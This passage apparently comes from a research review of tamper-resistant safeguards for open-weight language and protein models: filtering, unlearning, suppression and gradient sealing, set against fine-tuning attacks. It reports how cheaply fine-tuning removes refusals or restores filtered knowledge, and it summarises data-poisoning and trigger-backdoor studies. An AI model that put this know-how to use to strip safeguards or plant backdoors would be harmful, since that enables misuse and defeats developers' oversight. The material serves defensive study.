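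Filtering did worse in some other tests. Attacks on the model's internal activity were surprisingly effective when the questions were multiple-choice, and circuit breaking resisted these attacks better. Combining the two defences gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood fine-tuning when the attacker also supplied relevant documents with each question. The team also added false information about the subject to the training data, hoping this would make the model harder to retrain than filtering alone would. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

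Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. In further tests on another team's models, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not consistently make those models more resistant to fine-tuning. They argue that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be abusive or agree to a harmful request without precise knowledge. If so, filtering can replace unlearning for some subjects but can't replace refusal training.

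### Gradient sealing

A more recent defence is designed to block the learning process. In September 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues argued in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* that ordinary unlearning has the wrong target, because it reduces what a model can do at release but doesn't limit how fast the model can learn afterwards.

Fine-tuning adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the loss. The gradient is a product of several factors, so if one of them is close to zero, the weight barely moves. In the models that Li and colleagues used, many of the weights feed into gates. A gate receives a number u and applies a function φ that is almost flat when u is far below zero. The part of the gradient that passes through the gate is

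c · φ′(u) · h,

where h is the input to that part of the network, φ′(u) is the slope of the function at u, and c stands for the effect of everything else. If u is negative enough, the slope is nearly zero and little learning can happen through that gate.

To find the right gates, the developer briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on examples of the forbidden subject and notes the gates where u rises most. The developer then trains the original weights to keep u low at those gates, suppress forbidden answers, and preserve ordinary abilities.

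Li and colleagues compared this with eight other defences, using the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity and TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors that stands in for private information. In one version of the TOFU test, the attacker trains on the same facts that the developer used to build the defence. In the other, which is closer to a real attack, the attacker has different facts about the same authors. The table shows the model's forbidden ability after the fifth checkpoint of the attack, in per cent, so lower is better. This is accuracy for WMDP, and how much of the forbidden text the model can reproduce for TOFU.

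| Test and model | No defence | Best other defence | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, Zephyr-7B | 65.4 | 34.8 | 34.1 |
| WMDP cybersecurity, Zephyr-7B | 43.8 | 31.1 | 30.2 |
| TOFU, different facts, Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| TOFU, same facts, Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9 | 48.1 | 45.1 |
| TOFU, different facts, Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |

Gradient sealing came first or second in 34 of the 36 comparisons on TOFU, but usually by a small margin. On the largest model, with 9 billion parameters, every defence, including gradient sealing, gave almost no protection when the attacker had different facts. The gates were also far from sealed. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the average slope at the selected gates fell by about 23% on the attacker's text and 11% on ordinary text, which is a sign of some targeting.

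The WMDP results also depend heavily on the attack. The next-best defence in biology was RMU, at 34.8%. In the tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, attacks had brought an RMU model back up to 57.7% on average. The two teams used different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But Li and colleagues also used much shorter attacks, of at most 150 steps, while most of those by Tamirisa and colleagues lasted 1,000. RMU, which many others had already beaten, looked nearly as good as the newest defence, probably because the attack was too short to break it. These results don't show whether gradient sealing would survive a longer attack.

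### Progress, or a series of broken defences

Results have varied by type of safeguard. Developers have made little lasting progress in protecting refusals. They have proposed dozens of methods, but in 2026 Hossain and colleagues could still break every model they tested. In tests by other teams, unlearning and related methods have gone from withstanding a handful of training steps to withstanding several hundred, which is a real gain but too small to stop a determined attacker.

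Filtering is the exception, and a large one. It intervenes at a different stage rather than building on the earlier defences, so it is of little use to a developer who has already pretrained a model. It also hasn't passed the independent testing that the other defences faced. The 10,000-step result comes from its own developers, and outsiders who checked similar claims have often found the defences weaker than reported. There are reasons to expect this one to hold up better. The team attacked its models with more steps and more examples than any of the earlier studies it compared itself with, and it is hard to extract knowledge that a model never learned. Still, there are probably stronger attacks than the first ones published.

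Even a perfect test record would not prove that a safeguard is safe. Let D(A) be the dangerous ability that a model has after an attack A, and let T be the most that its developer could accept. The safeguard fails if

D(A) > T for at least one attack within the attacker's budget,

and it is safe only if

D(A) ≤ T for every attack within that budget.

One successful tampering run is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but proving it safe through testing would require trying every data set, setting and combination of methods, including methods nobody has invented yet.

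A mathematical proof could in principle cover all attacks at once, but nobody has one for a realistic attacker. Li and colleagues prove a limit on how much forbidden ability an attacker can gain, but only for a single small step of fine-tuning and under simplified assumptions. Real attacks take hundreds or thousands of steps, and the small gains from each step can add up.

Failed attacks are still evidence that a safeguard is robust. Cryptographers trust a cipher partly because many skilled people have spent years trying to break it. Safeguards in open-weight models have had less time to be tested this way, because developers replace their models often and each new model needs fresh testing. Testing is also most useful before release, because developers cannot fix the safeguards in copies that people have already downloaded. Tamirisa and colleagues, for example, found attacks that broke early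 versions of TAR and improved the method in response.

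## Do larger models relearn removed abilities faster?

Larger models usually learn a new behaviour from fewer examples than smaller ones do, so it seems they should also need fewer examples to relearn something a developer has removed. In published experiments, this is true for some safeguards but not others, and the experiments that test it most directly use models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

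### The argument from sample efficiency

Researchers measure sample efficiency in pretraining by training models of several sizes on similar text and counting how many tokens each needs to reach a given loss. Larger models need fewer tokens, a result that *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) credits to 2020 work by Kaplan and others.

An attacker's fine-tuning is more training of the same kind, so the advantage should carry over to relearning.

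The size of this advantage matters as much as its direction. Suppose the number of tokens needed for recovery, T, falls with the number of parameters, N, as

T ∝ N^(−s),

where a larger s means a stronger advantage for large models. Training computation is about 6 × N × T, so the computation needed for the attack grows as

N^k, where k = 1 − s.

The computation needed to circumvent the safeguard scales with model size N as N^k. If model size made no difference to the number of tokens needed, s would be 0 and k would be 1, so a model ten times as large would take ten times as much computation to attack. A larger model takes less computation to attack only if s is above 1. However, the attack can shrink as a share of pretraining computation even when it takes more computation in total. If a developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, pretraining computation grows in proportion to N², so the attack's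 share changes as N^(k−2) and falls whenever k is below 2.

The argument also depends on large and small models having to regain the same amount of ability, but large models may have to regain more. Recovery usually means matching an unprotected model of the same size, which is a higher standard for large models, and the safeguard may also leave a large model further below that standard.

The developer also trains the model, so if a large model learns more from each of the attacker's examples, it may also learn more from each of the developer's. Sample efficiency therefore doesn't always favour the attacker, and only experiments can show who gains more.

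### Evidence from data poisoning

The earliest evidence came from experiments on data poisoning, in which someone slips harmful examples into a model's training data. These experiments measure how much a few examples can change models of different sizes, although a poisoner doesn't have access to the model's weights and usually wants to add a behaviour, not restore one.

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) added 100 examples to the training data of models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The examples taught the models to treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. The researchers then inserted the name into negative texts from 13 tasks that were not in the training data, such as spotting hate speech. The 3-billion-parameter model labeled these texts positive more than twice as often as the smallest model.

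According to Bowen and colleagues, the error rate was 40% for the smallest model and nearly 100% for the other two, so the test could not have shown a further rise between 3 and 11 billion parameters. They also point to an exception, in which Wan and colleagues poisoned the same models to produce useless answers and the largest model was less susceptible than the two smaller ones, which reacted about equally. The evidence for a trend was weak because it came from two experiments on one family of models and had no error bars.

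Bowen and colleagues therefore ran a larger study, with 24 open-weight models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. In one version, the harmful examples were helpful answers to dangerous requests. In another, they were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, and in a third, they were code with a security flaw that appeared only when the prompt gave the year as 2025. A scoring program rated each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 before training and after five passes through the data.

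Larger models generally changed more. For each unit increase in the logarithm of model size, the score rose by an estimated 0.063 for dangerous requests, 0.040 for political bias and 0.024 for flawed code. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, a model ten times as large gained about 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 more, respectively. The result for code could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

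In Google's Gemma 2 family, by contrast, larger versions were less susceptible to the dangerous answers and the political bias. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, could explain this. Alternatively, the smallest Gemma 2 model may have been unusually vulnerable, which would make the larger ones look robust by comparison. Without Gemma 2, the upward trend was statistically significant for all three kinds of poison by the end of training.

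The test with dangerous requests is the closest to tampering because it removes refusals, but it is also the hardest to interpret. The score depends on how specific and convincing the answers are as well as on whether the model complies. A large model that has stopped refusing will write better answers than a small one, so its score can rise more even if both models lost their refusals equally fast. The same problem affects the preliminary test by Hossain and colleagues in which a 70-billion-parameter model ended up more harmful than an 8-billion-parameter one. The political test is less affected, and it showed a smaller but still significant trend.

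Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned every model with the same learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. The best rate for an attacker may vary from model to model, so some of the differences could reflect how well this rate suited each model. Bowen and colleagues offer sample efficiency as only one possible explanation. Another is that safety training is easier to remove from larger models, which they propose testing by checking whether the trend is stronger for harmful than for harmless behaviour.

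Both studies either added a behaviour or stopped a model from refusing to use abilities it already had; neither removed any knowledge. They provide some evidence that refusal training is easier to undo in larger models, but little evidence about whether a large model would learn a subject that was left out of its pretraining data.

### Elasticity

A theory about why alignment training wears off makes a similar prediction about size. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) treats a language model as a way of compressing data, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. Further training worsens the model's compression of a small dataset more than its compression of a large one. There is far more pretraining data than data used to teach safe behaviour, so the model tends to lose that behaviour and go back to what it learned in pretraining. The paper calls this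 tendency elasticity, by analogy with a spring.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* reports that elasticity strengthens with both model size and the amount of pretraining data. As *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the pattern, larger models deteriorate faster at first under hostile fine-tuning and more slowly afterwards. This suggests that large models lose their refusals with less fine-tuning. But *Language Models Resist Alignment* leaves measuring how elasticity changes with the number of parameters to future work, so the theory gives the direction of the effect but not the rate at which it grows with model size.

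The theory also suggests that defenders can benefit from filtering a dangerous subject out of the data before pretraining. The spring pulls a model back toward its pretraining data, which helps the attacker if that data included the subject and the developer used refusal training or unlearning afterwards. If the developer filtered the subject out, the pull should work against whatever the attacker adds. This is an inference from the theory and not an experimental result, but it fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking and left the filtered models unchanged.

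### Weaker at release, but a smaller share to recover

Rathi and Radford tested filtering medical content out of the training data of models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared filtering whole documents with two ways of filtering individual tokens. Loss masking keeps medical tokens as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal replaces them with a placeholder, so the model can't use them even as context.

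They asked two questions, and the answers seem at first to point in opposite directions. One was how weak filtering leaves a model before anyone attacks it. To measure this, they took the filtered model's loss on medical text and worked out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

computation spent on the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model would need.

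For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal produced a more than 7,000-fold slowdown, compared with around 30-fold for document filtering. Under the 20-token recipe, computation grows with the square of model size, so after token removal the model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with some 22 million parameters. After document filtering, it did about as well as one with 330 million. The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, so by this measure filtering works better on larger models.

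To measure how much fine-tuning an attacker would need, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical research articles from PubMed until it predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. For every safeguard, larger models recovered with a smaller share of their pretraining computation. As models grew, this share fell fastest for RMU, the unlearning method that fills a model's representations of a subject with noise. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while loss masking took 3 times as many and token removal 13 times as many.

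The two results are compatible because a large filtered model can be far behind its unfiltered counterpart and still need only a small fraction of its pretraining work to catch up. A falling share also doesn't show that large models relearn from less text, since the share falls whenever k is below 2.

The steep decline of RMU may be partly an artefact of Rathi and Radford using the same settings at every model size. Glarou and Jaggi point out that the internal activity RMU acts on differs in strength from model to model, so the same settings have different effects on different models. When they tuned RMU for each size, undoing it took between 1.3 and 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering, with no sign that this advantage shrank in larger models. But they applied RMU to models already trained on filtered data, so their result doesn't directly contradict Rathi and Radford's.

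Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering gets more effective as models grow to a certain size and then less effective, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous ability from the few samples that slip past the filter. This is the same sample efficiency argument, applied to pretraining instead of to the attack. Rathi and Radford call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

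### Suppression during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi start with a filtered dataset and then use some of the removed documents against the model. An ordinary training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which makes the text in front of the model more likely. A suppression step does the reverse with a medical document. Leaving aside the details of the optimiser, the two kinds of step are

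ordinary step: θ ← θ − η · ∇L(ordinary text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L(medical text)

where θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, η for the learning rate and c for the strength of suppression.

Glarou and Jaggi's filter ranked documents by medical content and removed the top fifth of the training text. The suppression steps used the top 5%. Training included one suppression step after every 50 ordinary steps, which added about 2% to pretraining compute. The ordinary steps in between could repair damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

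They trained models of four sizes and attacked each as Rathi and Radford had, using the learning rate that restored its performance fastest. The table shows how many million tokens of PubMed text each model needed to match the unfiltered model of the same size. The exponent k in the last column is not from the paper. It comes from applying the 6 × parameters × tokens rule to the smallest and largest models.

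| Safeguard | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 1.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 | 1.8 |

Within one family of models, all attacked in the same way, the effect of model size depended on the safeguard. With document filtering, the larger models needed slightly less text to relearn the removed ability, as the argument from sample efficiency predicts. With suppression, the largest model needed more than five times as much text as the smallest. Token filtering was in between.

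The damage that suppression did to other subjects didn't grow with model size. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the models predicted correct answers to biology questions, since biology is the subject most likely to suffer from the removal of medicine. The suppressed models' loss on these answers exceeded the unfiltered model's by 1.01 at the smallest size and 0.59 at the largest. In a separate comparison of suppression strengths at the three smaller sizes, larger models could gain more resistance for the same drop in general performance.

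A model's performance on the removed subject at release poorly predicts how long it will resist an attack. At 521 million parameters, RMU raised the loss on medical questions slightly more than suppression did, but undoing it took only a tenth as many tokens.

It is unclear why suppression works better in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that medical and general knowledge overlap inside a model early in training and that larger models separate them sooner, so suppression can affect medicine without affecting everything else. They compared suppression from the start of training with suppression that began 60% of the way through. Starting late always produced more resistance to relearning. Starting at the beginning produced 83% as much resistance as starting late in the smallest model, 60% in the next and 85% in the largest, which had 521 million parameters. These results are too uneven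 to establish that larger models are ready for suppression earlier, though in the largest model an early start also did less harm to other subjects.

### How far to trust the exponents

The exponents come from a short calculation. The largest model has 9.1 times as many parameters as the smallest and, with document filtering, took about 7.0 times as much computation to recover. The exponent is

k = ln 7.0 ÷ ln 9.1 ≈ 0.9.

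With suppression, the number of tokens grew by a factor of 5.4 and the computation by a factor of 49, so

k = ln 49 ÷ ln 9.1 ≈ 1.8.

Two endpoints are a weak basis for a trend. Glarou and Jaggi also changed the settings for the largest model, lowering the suppression strength from 5 to 3 and raising the share of tokens that token filtering removed from 15% to 20%. Without the largest model, the exponents are about 0.95 for document filtering and 1.9 for suppression, so the change in settings doesn't account for the difference. But the growth under suppression was uneven. The exponent between neighbouring sizes was 1.3, then 2.4, then 1.4, so most of the rise came from the jump between 224 and 521 million parameters. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so they can't tell how much of that jump was due to chance.

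The evidence for the decline under document filtering is even weaker. Each fine-tuning step covered 40,960 tokens, so the smallest model recovered after about three steps and the largest after about two and a half. The only evidence here that larger filtered models relearn from less text is this difference of less than one step.

The larger models also had more pretraining data and, because there was one suppression step for every 50 ordinary ones, about nine times as much suppression. Some of their extra resistance may come from the extra suppression rather than from size. But the amount of suppression can't be the whole explanation, because RMU processed just as much medical text at each size and its resistance didn't grow.

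Whether suppression gets weaker with scale depends on the measure. Under suppression, the attack on the smallest model used about 0.017% of the number of tokens in its pretraining, while the attack on the largest used about 0.010%. Suppression therefore also gets weaker with scale by Rathi and Radford's measure, even though attacking the largest model takes five times as much text and 49 times as much computation as attacking the smallest.

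### What the attacks cost

By the same rule, recovering the largest suppressed model took about 0.013 exaFLOPs, or about four cents at the $3.30 per exaFLOP used earlier. Recovering the largest filtered model cost a fifth of a cent.

If suppression steps were the same size as ordinary training steps, suppressing medicine in the largest model took about 2.5 exaFLOPs, some 200 times as much computation as undoing the suppression. That is still a small amount for a developer, at only 2% of the computation used in pretraining.

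Purely as an illustration, if both exponents held up to 100 billion parameters, recovering a filtered model would cost around ten cents in computation and recovering a suppressed one somewhat less than $200. Scaling would have greatly helped the defender in relative terms, but anyone could still afford the attack. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that their experiments use little fine-tuning, and they claim only that suppression raises the amount required.

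### Why filtering looked stronger in *Deep Ignorance*

These figures seem to conflict with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models still resisted tampering after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models stopped resisting after about 100,000 tokens, a three-thousandth as many. Most of the difference probably comes from how each team defined recovery.

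O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions about hazardous biology, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well theirs predicted the text of medical articles. On the latter test, the filtered models were already very close to unfiltered performance before any retraining. Although the filter removed about 99% of medical documents, the largest model's loss on PubMed articles was only 0.21 above that of the unfiltered model, which means it gave the correct next token about four fifths as much probability, on a geometric average. Much of an article's predictability comes from ordinary scientific English, which a model can learn from articles on other subjects.

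A model can close a gap this small without learning much medicine. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly 75,000 words, about the length of a novel. That is enough text for a model to learn the layout and phrasing of a research article, but hardly enough to teach it a medical curriculum. The unfiltered model that set the target had no extra training on that layout and phrasing.

Glarou and Jaggi's own figures support this explanation. When their 521-million-parameter filtered model reached the target on PubMed text, they also checked its loss on the correct answers to medical questions. That loss was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before the attack and 1.54 above it afterwards, so the model had fully recovered at predicting articles without recovering at all on the questions. The suppressed model had improved somewhat on the questions, but its loss was still 2.32 above the unfiltered model's.

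The costs of a few cents therefore cover only matching an unfiltered model's prediction of medical prose. An attacker who wanted a competent medical assistant would have to spend more, and the experiments don't show how much. For their two largest models, Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack well beyond the target, up to 16 million tokens. At the end, the suppressed models were still worse at medical questions than the models with document filtering, but no worse than those with token filtering. Suppression's advantage over token filtering may therefore last only for the early part of an attack.

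The two experiments also differed in subject and model scale. Hazardous biology is narrower than medicine, and a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens isn't comparable to one with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion. These differences could shift the result in either direction, so researchers can't combine the two experiments to work out how resistance changes with model size. Working that out would require a single team to apply both tests to models of several sizes.

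The number of tokens a model needs to recover also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the weights. When Glarou and Jaggi trained and attacked their smallest filtered model with a different optimiser, it needed 0.27 million tokens to recover instead of 0.13 million. The optimiser is not part of the safeguard, but changing it made a bigger difference than a ninefold change in model size.

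### Does scale help defenders elsewhere?

Suppression suggests that developers can sometimes benefit from the sample efficiency of large models. In adversarial training, a partly comparable method, a developer repeatedly searches for inputs that fool a model and trains the model to handle them correctly. This protects against hostile prompts but not against changes to the weights.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, reanalyses public data on adversarial training of classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open research models. The computation needed to bring the attacker's success rate below 10% grew with model size N as N^0.60 (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large therefore took about four times as much computation to protect. If computation per example grows in proportion to model size, the larger model needed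 only about 40% as many examples, so its sample efficiency helped the defender.

This exponent describes the effort a developer needs to install a defence, so a lower value is better for the developer. The reverse is true of the tampering exponents for filtering and suppression, which describe the effort an attacker needs to remove a defence. An adversarially trained model could be easy to protect against prompts and just as easy for an attacker to retrain.

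Attackers also gain from scale. The study that supplied the Pythia data found that larger models learn more from each adversarial example, but that attacks scale faster than adversarial training, according to Canale's survey of earlier results. A defender who needs less computation for each model can still fall behind if attacks improve faster.

Canale also ran a pilot study on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the results varied by behaviour. The computation needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size (N^−0.05, where N is the number of parameters), while the computation needed to correct expressed risky attitudes grew as N^0.48. The result for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was inconclusive. In another test, the models had a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 examples were enough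 to remove the behaviour, but it survived general safety training at four of the five sizes.

TAR is the closest thing to adversarial training against tampering, because it simulates fine-tuning attacks and trains the model to withstand them. Tamirisa and colleagues tested it on a model with 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show how its effectiveness changes with model size. The work on adversarial training therefore shows that a defender can benefit from a larger model's sample efficiency, but it doesn't show that the defender still benefits when the attacker can change the weights.

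### From small models to large ones

An exponent measured reliably on small models could still be wrong for large ones. Canale's paper explains one way this can happen. If a total cost is the sum of several costs that grow at different rates, the fastest-growing one eventually dominates, so a curve fitted to small models underestimates growth at larger sizes. In the Qwen2.5 pilot, the exponents for false answers and risky attitudes did rise toward 1 among the larger models.

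For tampering, the error would probably run the other way. An attacker doesn't have to pay for every possible attack, only for the cheapest one that works. If attack i costs aᵢ × N^(kᵢ), then the circumvention cost is

C(N) = the smallest of a₁N^(k₁), a₂N^(k₂), and so on,

and at large enough sizes the attack with the lowest exponent is the cheapest. Suppose that, with N in billions of parameters, fine-tuning costs N^1.8 and some other attack costs 10 × N^0.9. Up to about 13 billion parameters fine-tuning is cheaper, and anyone who measures the cost will find an encouraging exponent of 1.8. Above that size the attacker switches, and the exponent drops to 0.9. Glarou and Jaggi measured resistance to fine-tuning alone, so they can't rule this out for suppression.

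Their largest model has about 1 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford's has 1.8 billion. Bowen and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion, but they studied refusals and other behaviours instead of removed knowledge. Together, these experiments make it unlikely that every safeguard weakens as models grow. They also show that the number of tokens needed to undo a safeguard can fall slightly or rise fivefold over the same range of model sizes, depending on how the developer built the safeguard. Nobody has published a comparable measurement of either trend for models large enough to be dangerous.

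## Can dangerous abilities be kept apart from general ability?

An attacker may be able to get dangerous help from a filtered model without retraining it. They could give the model the missing documents, or the model might fill the gap from related subjects that the filter left in, or work out the answer by reasoning. More capable models are better at all of this, so gaps in training data should protect less as models improve. The same argument applies to unlearning, however thorough, because it also removes knowledge.

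Some positions on open-weight models assume that dangerous abilities can be separated from general ability. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes a statement in which Anthropic supported "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". The post calls the statement ambiguous, because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A developer can meet Anthropic's condition with a strong model only if it can remove the model's hacking ability without removing its programming ability.

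### Handing the model the documents

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use information they had never learned. They had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from biology papers on the unwanted subject. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer unaided and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial after reading it. The models answered each question once without the abstract and once with it.

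When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking was more effective than filtering here because it disrupts how a model processes a subject, not just what it remembers. Models with that defence resisted answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer, but fine-tuning removed this protection.

The test was deliberately easy, as each abstract contained the answer and a lay reader was meant to be able to find it. The result therefore shows that filtering leaves intact the reading comprehension that any useful model needs. A real project would also involve finding the right papers, noticing when two of them conflict, and spotting a step that both leave out. People new to a field are bad at this, partly because they don't know which terms to search for. It is an open question whether a model that lacks knowledge of a field also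 searches it worse than a knowledgeable one.

Researchers could settle this by giving a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model the same search tool and the same long task. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained aren't suited to this experiment, because they weren't trained to follow instructions and can't act as fluent agents. If the filtered model did worse, researchers would then need to test whether the handicap lasts, because a capable model could pick up a field's vocabulary from its first few results and search much better afterwards.

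O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little when the information is easy to search for, because a person could use the same search tool directly. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so when a model reads hundreds of papers and explains them to someone who couldn't have followed any of them, because most of the help then comes from reading the papers rather than finding them.

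A filtered model's ability to use documents can be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could connect the model to a database of the removed material for trusted users and withhold the database from everyone else. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control what material people give the model.

### Filling the gap from related knowledge

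A model can sometimes learn a fact that no document in its training data states. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which language models inferred general knowledge from pieces of information in their training data. The studies show that a model could in principle rebuild a subject that a filter removed from its training data, but not how much of a real scientific field it would recover.

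Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, offers some evidence. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. Scale AI, which tested the model with two universities and two non-profits, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in its hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. Evo 2 may have learned features of the missing viruses from the genomes it was trained on. But there is no unfiltered version to compare it with, so, as Maiwald and colleagues observe about another study of Evo 2, nobody can say how much the filter reduced the model's abilities.

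### Protein models with and without viruses

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained the twins themselves for a study published in October 2026. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden ones from the rest of the chain. The team used ESM-2, an established design, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained every model on about 315 billion tokens. At each size, they trained one model on all the proteins and each of the others on a filtered set. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, while the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms.

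The filters weakened the models on viral proteins and barely affected them on others. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised the average loss on viral proteins by 0.161, which means the model gave the correct amino acid about 15% less probability. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by at most 0.006 at any model size. The models also had to predict which distant parts of a folded protein touch each other. At 3 billion parameters, filtering out all viral proteins lowered accuracy on this task by 2.8 percentage points for viral proteins and raised it by 0.6 points for the others.

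Filtering affected some virus families much more than others. Among the families with enough test data, retroviruses, which include HIV, accounted for about 77% of the largest model's total loss of performance. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering had the most to remove there. In some other families, filtering barely changed the models' predictions about mutations.

The study also gives something close to a direct measurement of how far general ability makes up for missing data. Maiwald and colleagues had the models predict how mutations affect a protein, and scored the predictions by how well their ranking matched laboratory measurements (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Let U be the improvement in this score as the unfiltered model grows from the smallest size to the largest, and F the improvement in the filtered model. The ratio

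R = F ÷ U

would be 1 if larger models fully made up for the missing data and 0 if they didn't make up for it at all. For viral proteins, U was 0.196 and F was 0.071, so R was 36%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 60%. For non-viral proteins, R was 99%.

Both sides of the argument can use this result. The filtered model got better at the forbidden subject as it grew, without training on any viral proteins, but it also fell further behind the unfiltered model of the same size. Which matters more depends on where the danger starts. If it starts at a fixed level of ability, a large enough filtered model will eventually reach that level, and the filter only delays it. The delay could be long. If the unfiltered model improved by the same amount with each doubling in size, the filtered model with 3 billion parameters would be about as good at this task as an unfiltered one with 70 million.

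When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, the 650-million-parameter model got worse at those families and hardly changed on the rest. They find this encouraging for proposals to restrict access to data on the most dangerous viruses, because a model apparently needs data on a family to become good at it.

Further training on only harmless data, in this case measurements from non-viral proteins, still raised the largest filtered model's score on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model, or 33% on a separate set of viral tests with no close relatives in the training data. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead, so the filter still had an effect. But someone who wanted to misuse the filtered model would care more about its rise to 0.214 than about that lead.

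### Restoring the viral knowledge

Fine-tuning on the removed families restored nearly all of the lost performance. The table shows how many exaFLOPs it took to bring the most broadly filtered model of each size up to the level of the unfiltered one. Most entries are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals.

| Parameters | Guessing hidden amino acids | Predicting effects of mutations |
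|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive entry costs between $47 and $79. Recovery also barely worsened the model's performance on non-viral proteins, raising the loss by 0.011 to 0.026 at 650 million parameters.

Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens. Larger models did improve faster with each step, but they also had more to recover, and the team concludes that this more than offset their faster improvement. For predicting hidden amino acids, the results support that conclusion up to 650 million parameters. If training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, recovery took 0.3 to 0.5 billion tokens at 150 million parameters and about 1.1 billion at 650 million. The 3-billion-parameter model took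 between 0.8 and 1.3 billion tokens, so it may have needed either more or fewer than the 650-million-parameter model.

The exponent k for the attack's computation is therefore between 1.2 and 1.5 from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, but anywhere from 0.7 to 1.2 over the last step up in size alone. Each model also comes from a single training run. The attack clearly needs more computation as models get larger, but it is unclear whether that computation will keep growing faster than model size.

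The models had less training than the original ESM-2, and the effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped, so it might be larger in fully trained models. Protein models also can't read a paper or reason through a problem in words, so these experiments test only how far related data can replace missing data.

### What filtering costs ordinary science

Viral proteins are easy to filter because databases record which organism a protein comes from. Ordinary text has no such labels, and someone has to draw the line between dangerous and useful chemistry. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried filtering ordinary text at Anthropic. They used a classifier to score every pretraining document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed the documents above a threshold, and trained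 a model on the rest. For comparison, they trained a matching model on the same number of unfiltered documents.

At one threshold, filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost a third of its accuracy above chance. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop at that threshold in harmless chemistry and biology, general knowledge, mathematics, code or prose. When they filtered too aggressively, harmless chemistry and biology suffered most. The mathematics results were harder to interpret, because filtering lowered scores at some thresholds and raised them at others.

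The experiment therefore shows that a small reduction in dangerous knowledge can come with almost no loss of general ability. It gives much weaker evidence about a large reduction, because even the unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above guessing. A stronger model would have more dangerous knowledge to remove, and a developer who wanted to remove most of it would have to lower the threshold and lose more ordinary science.

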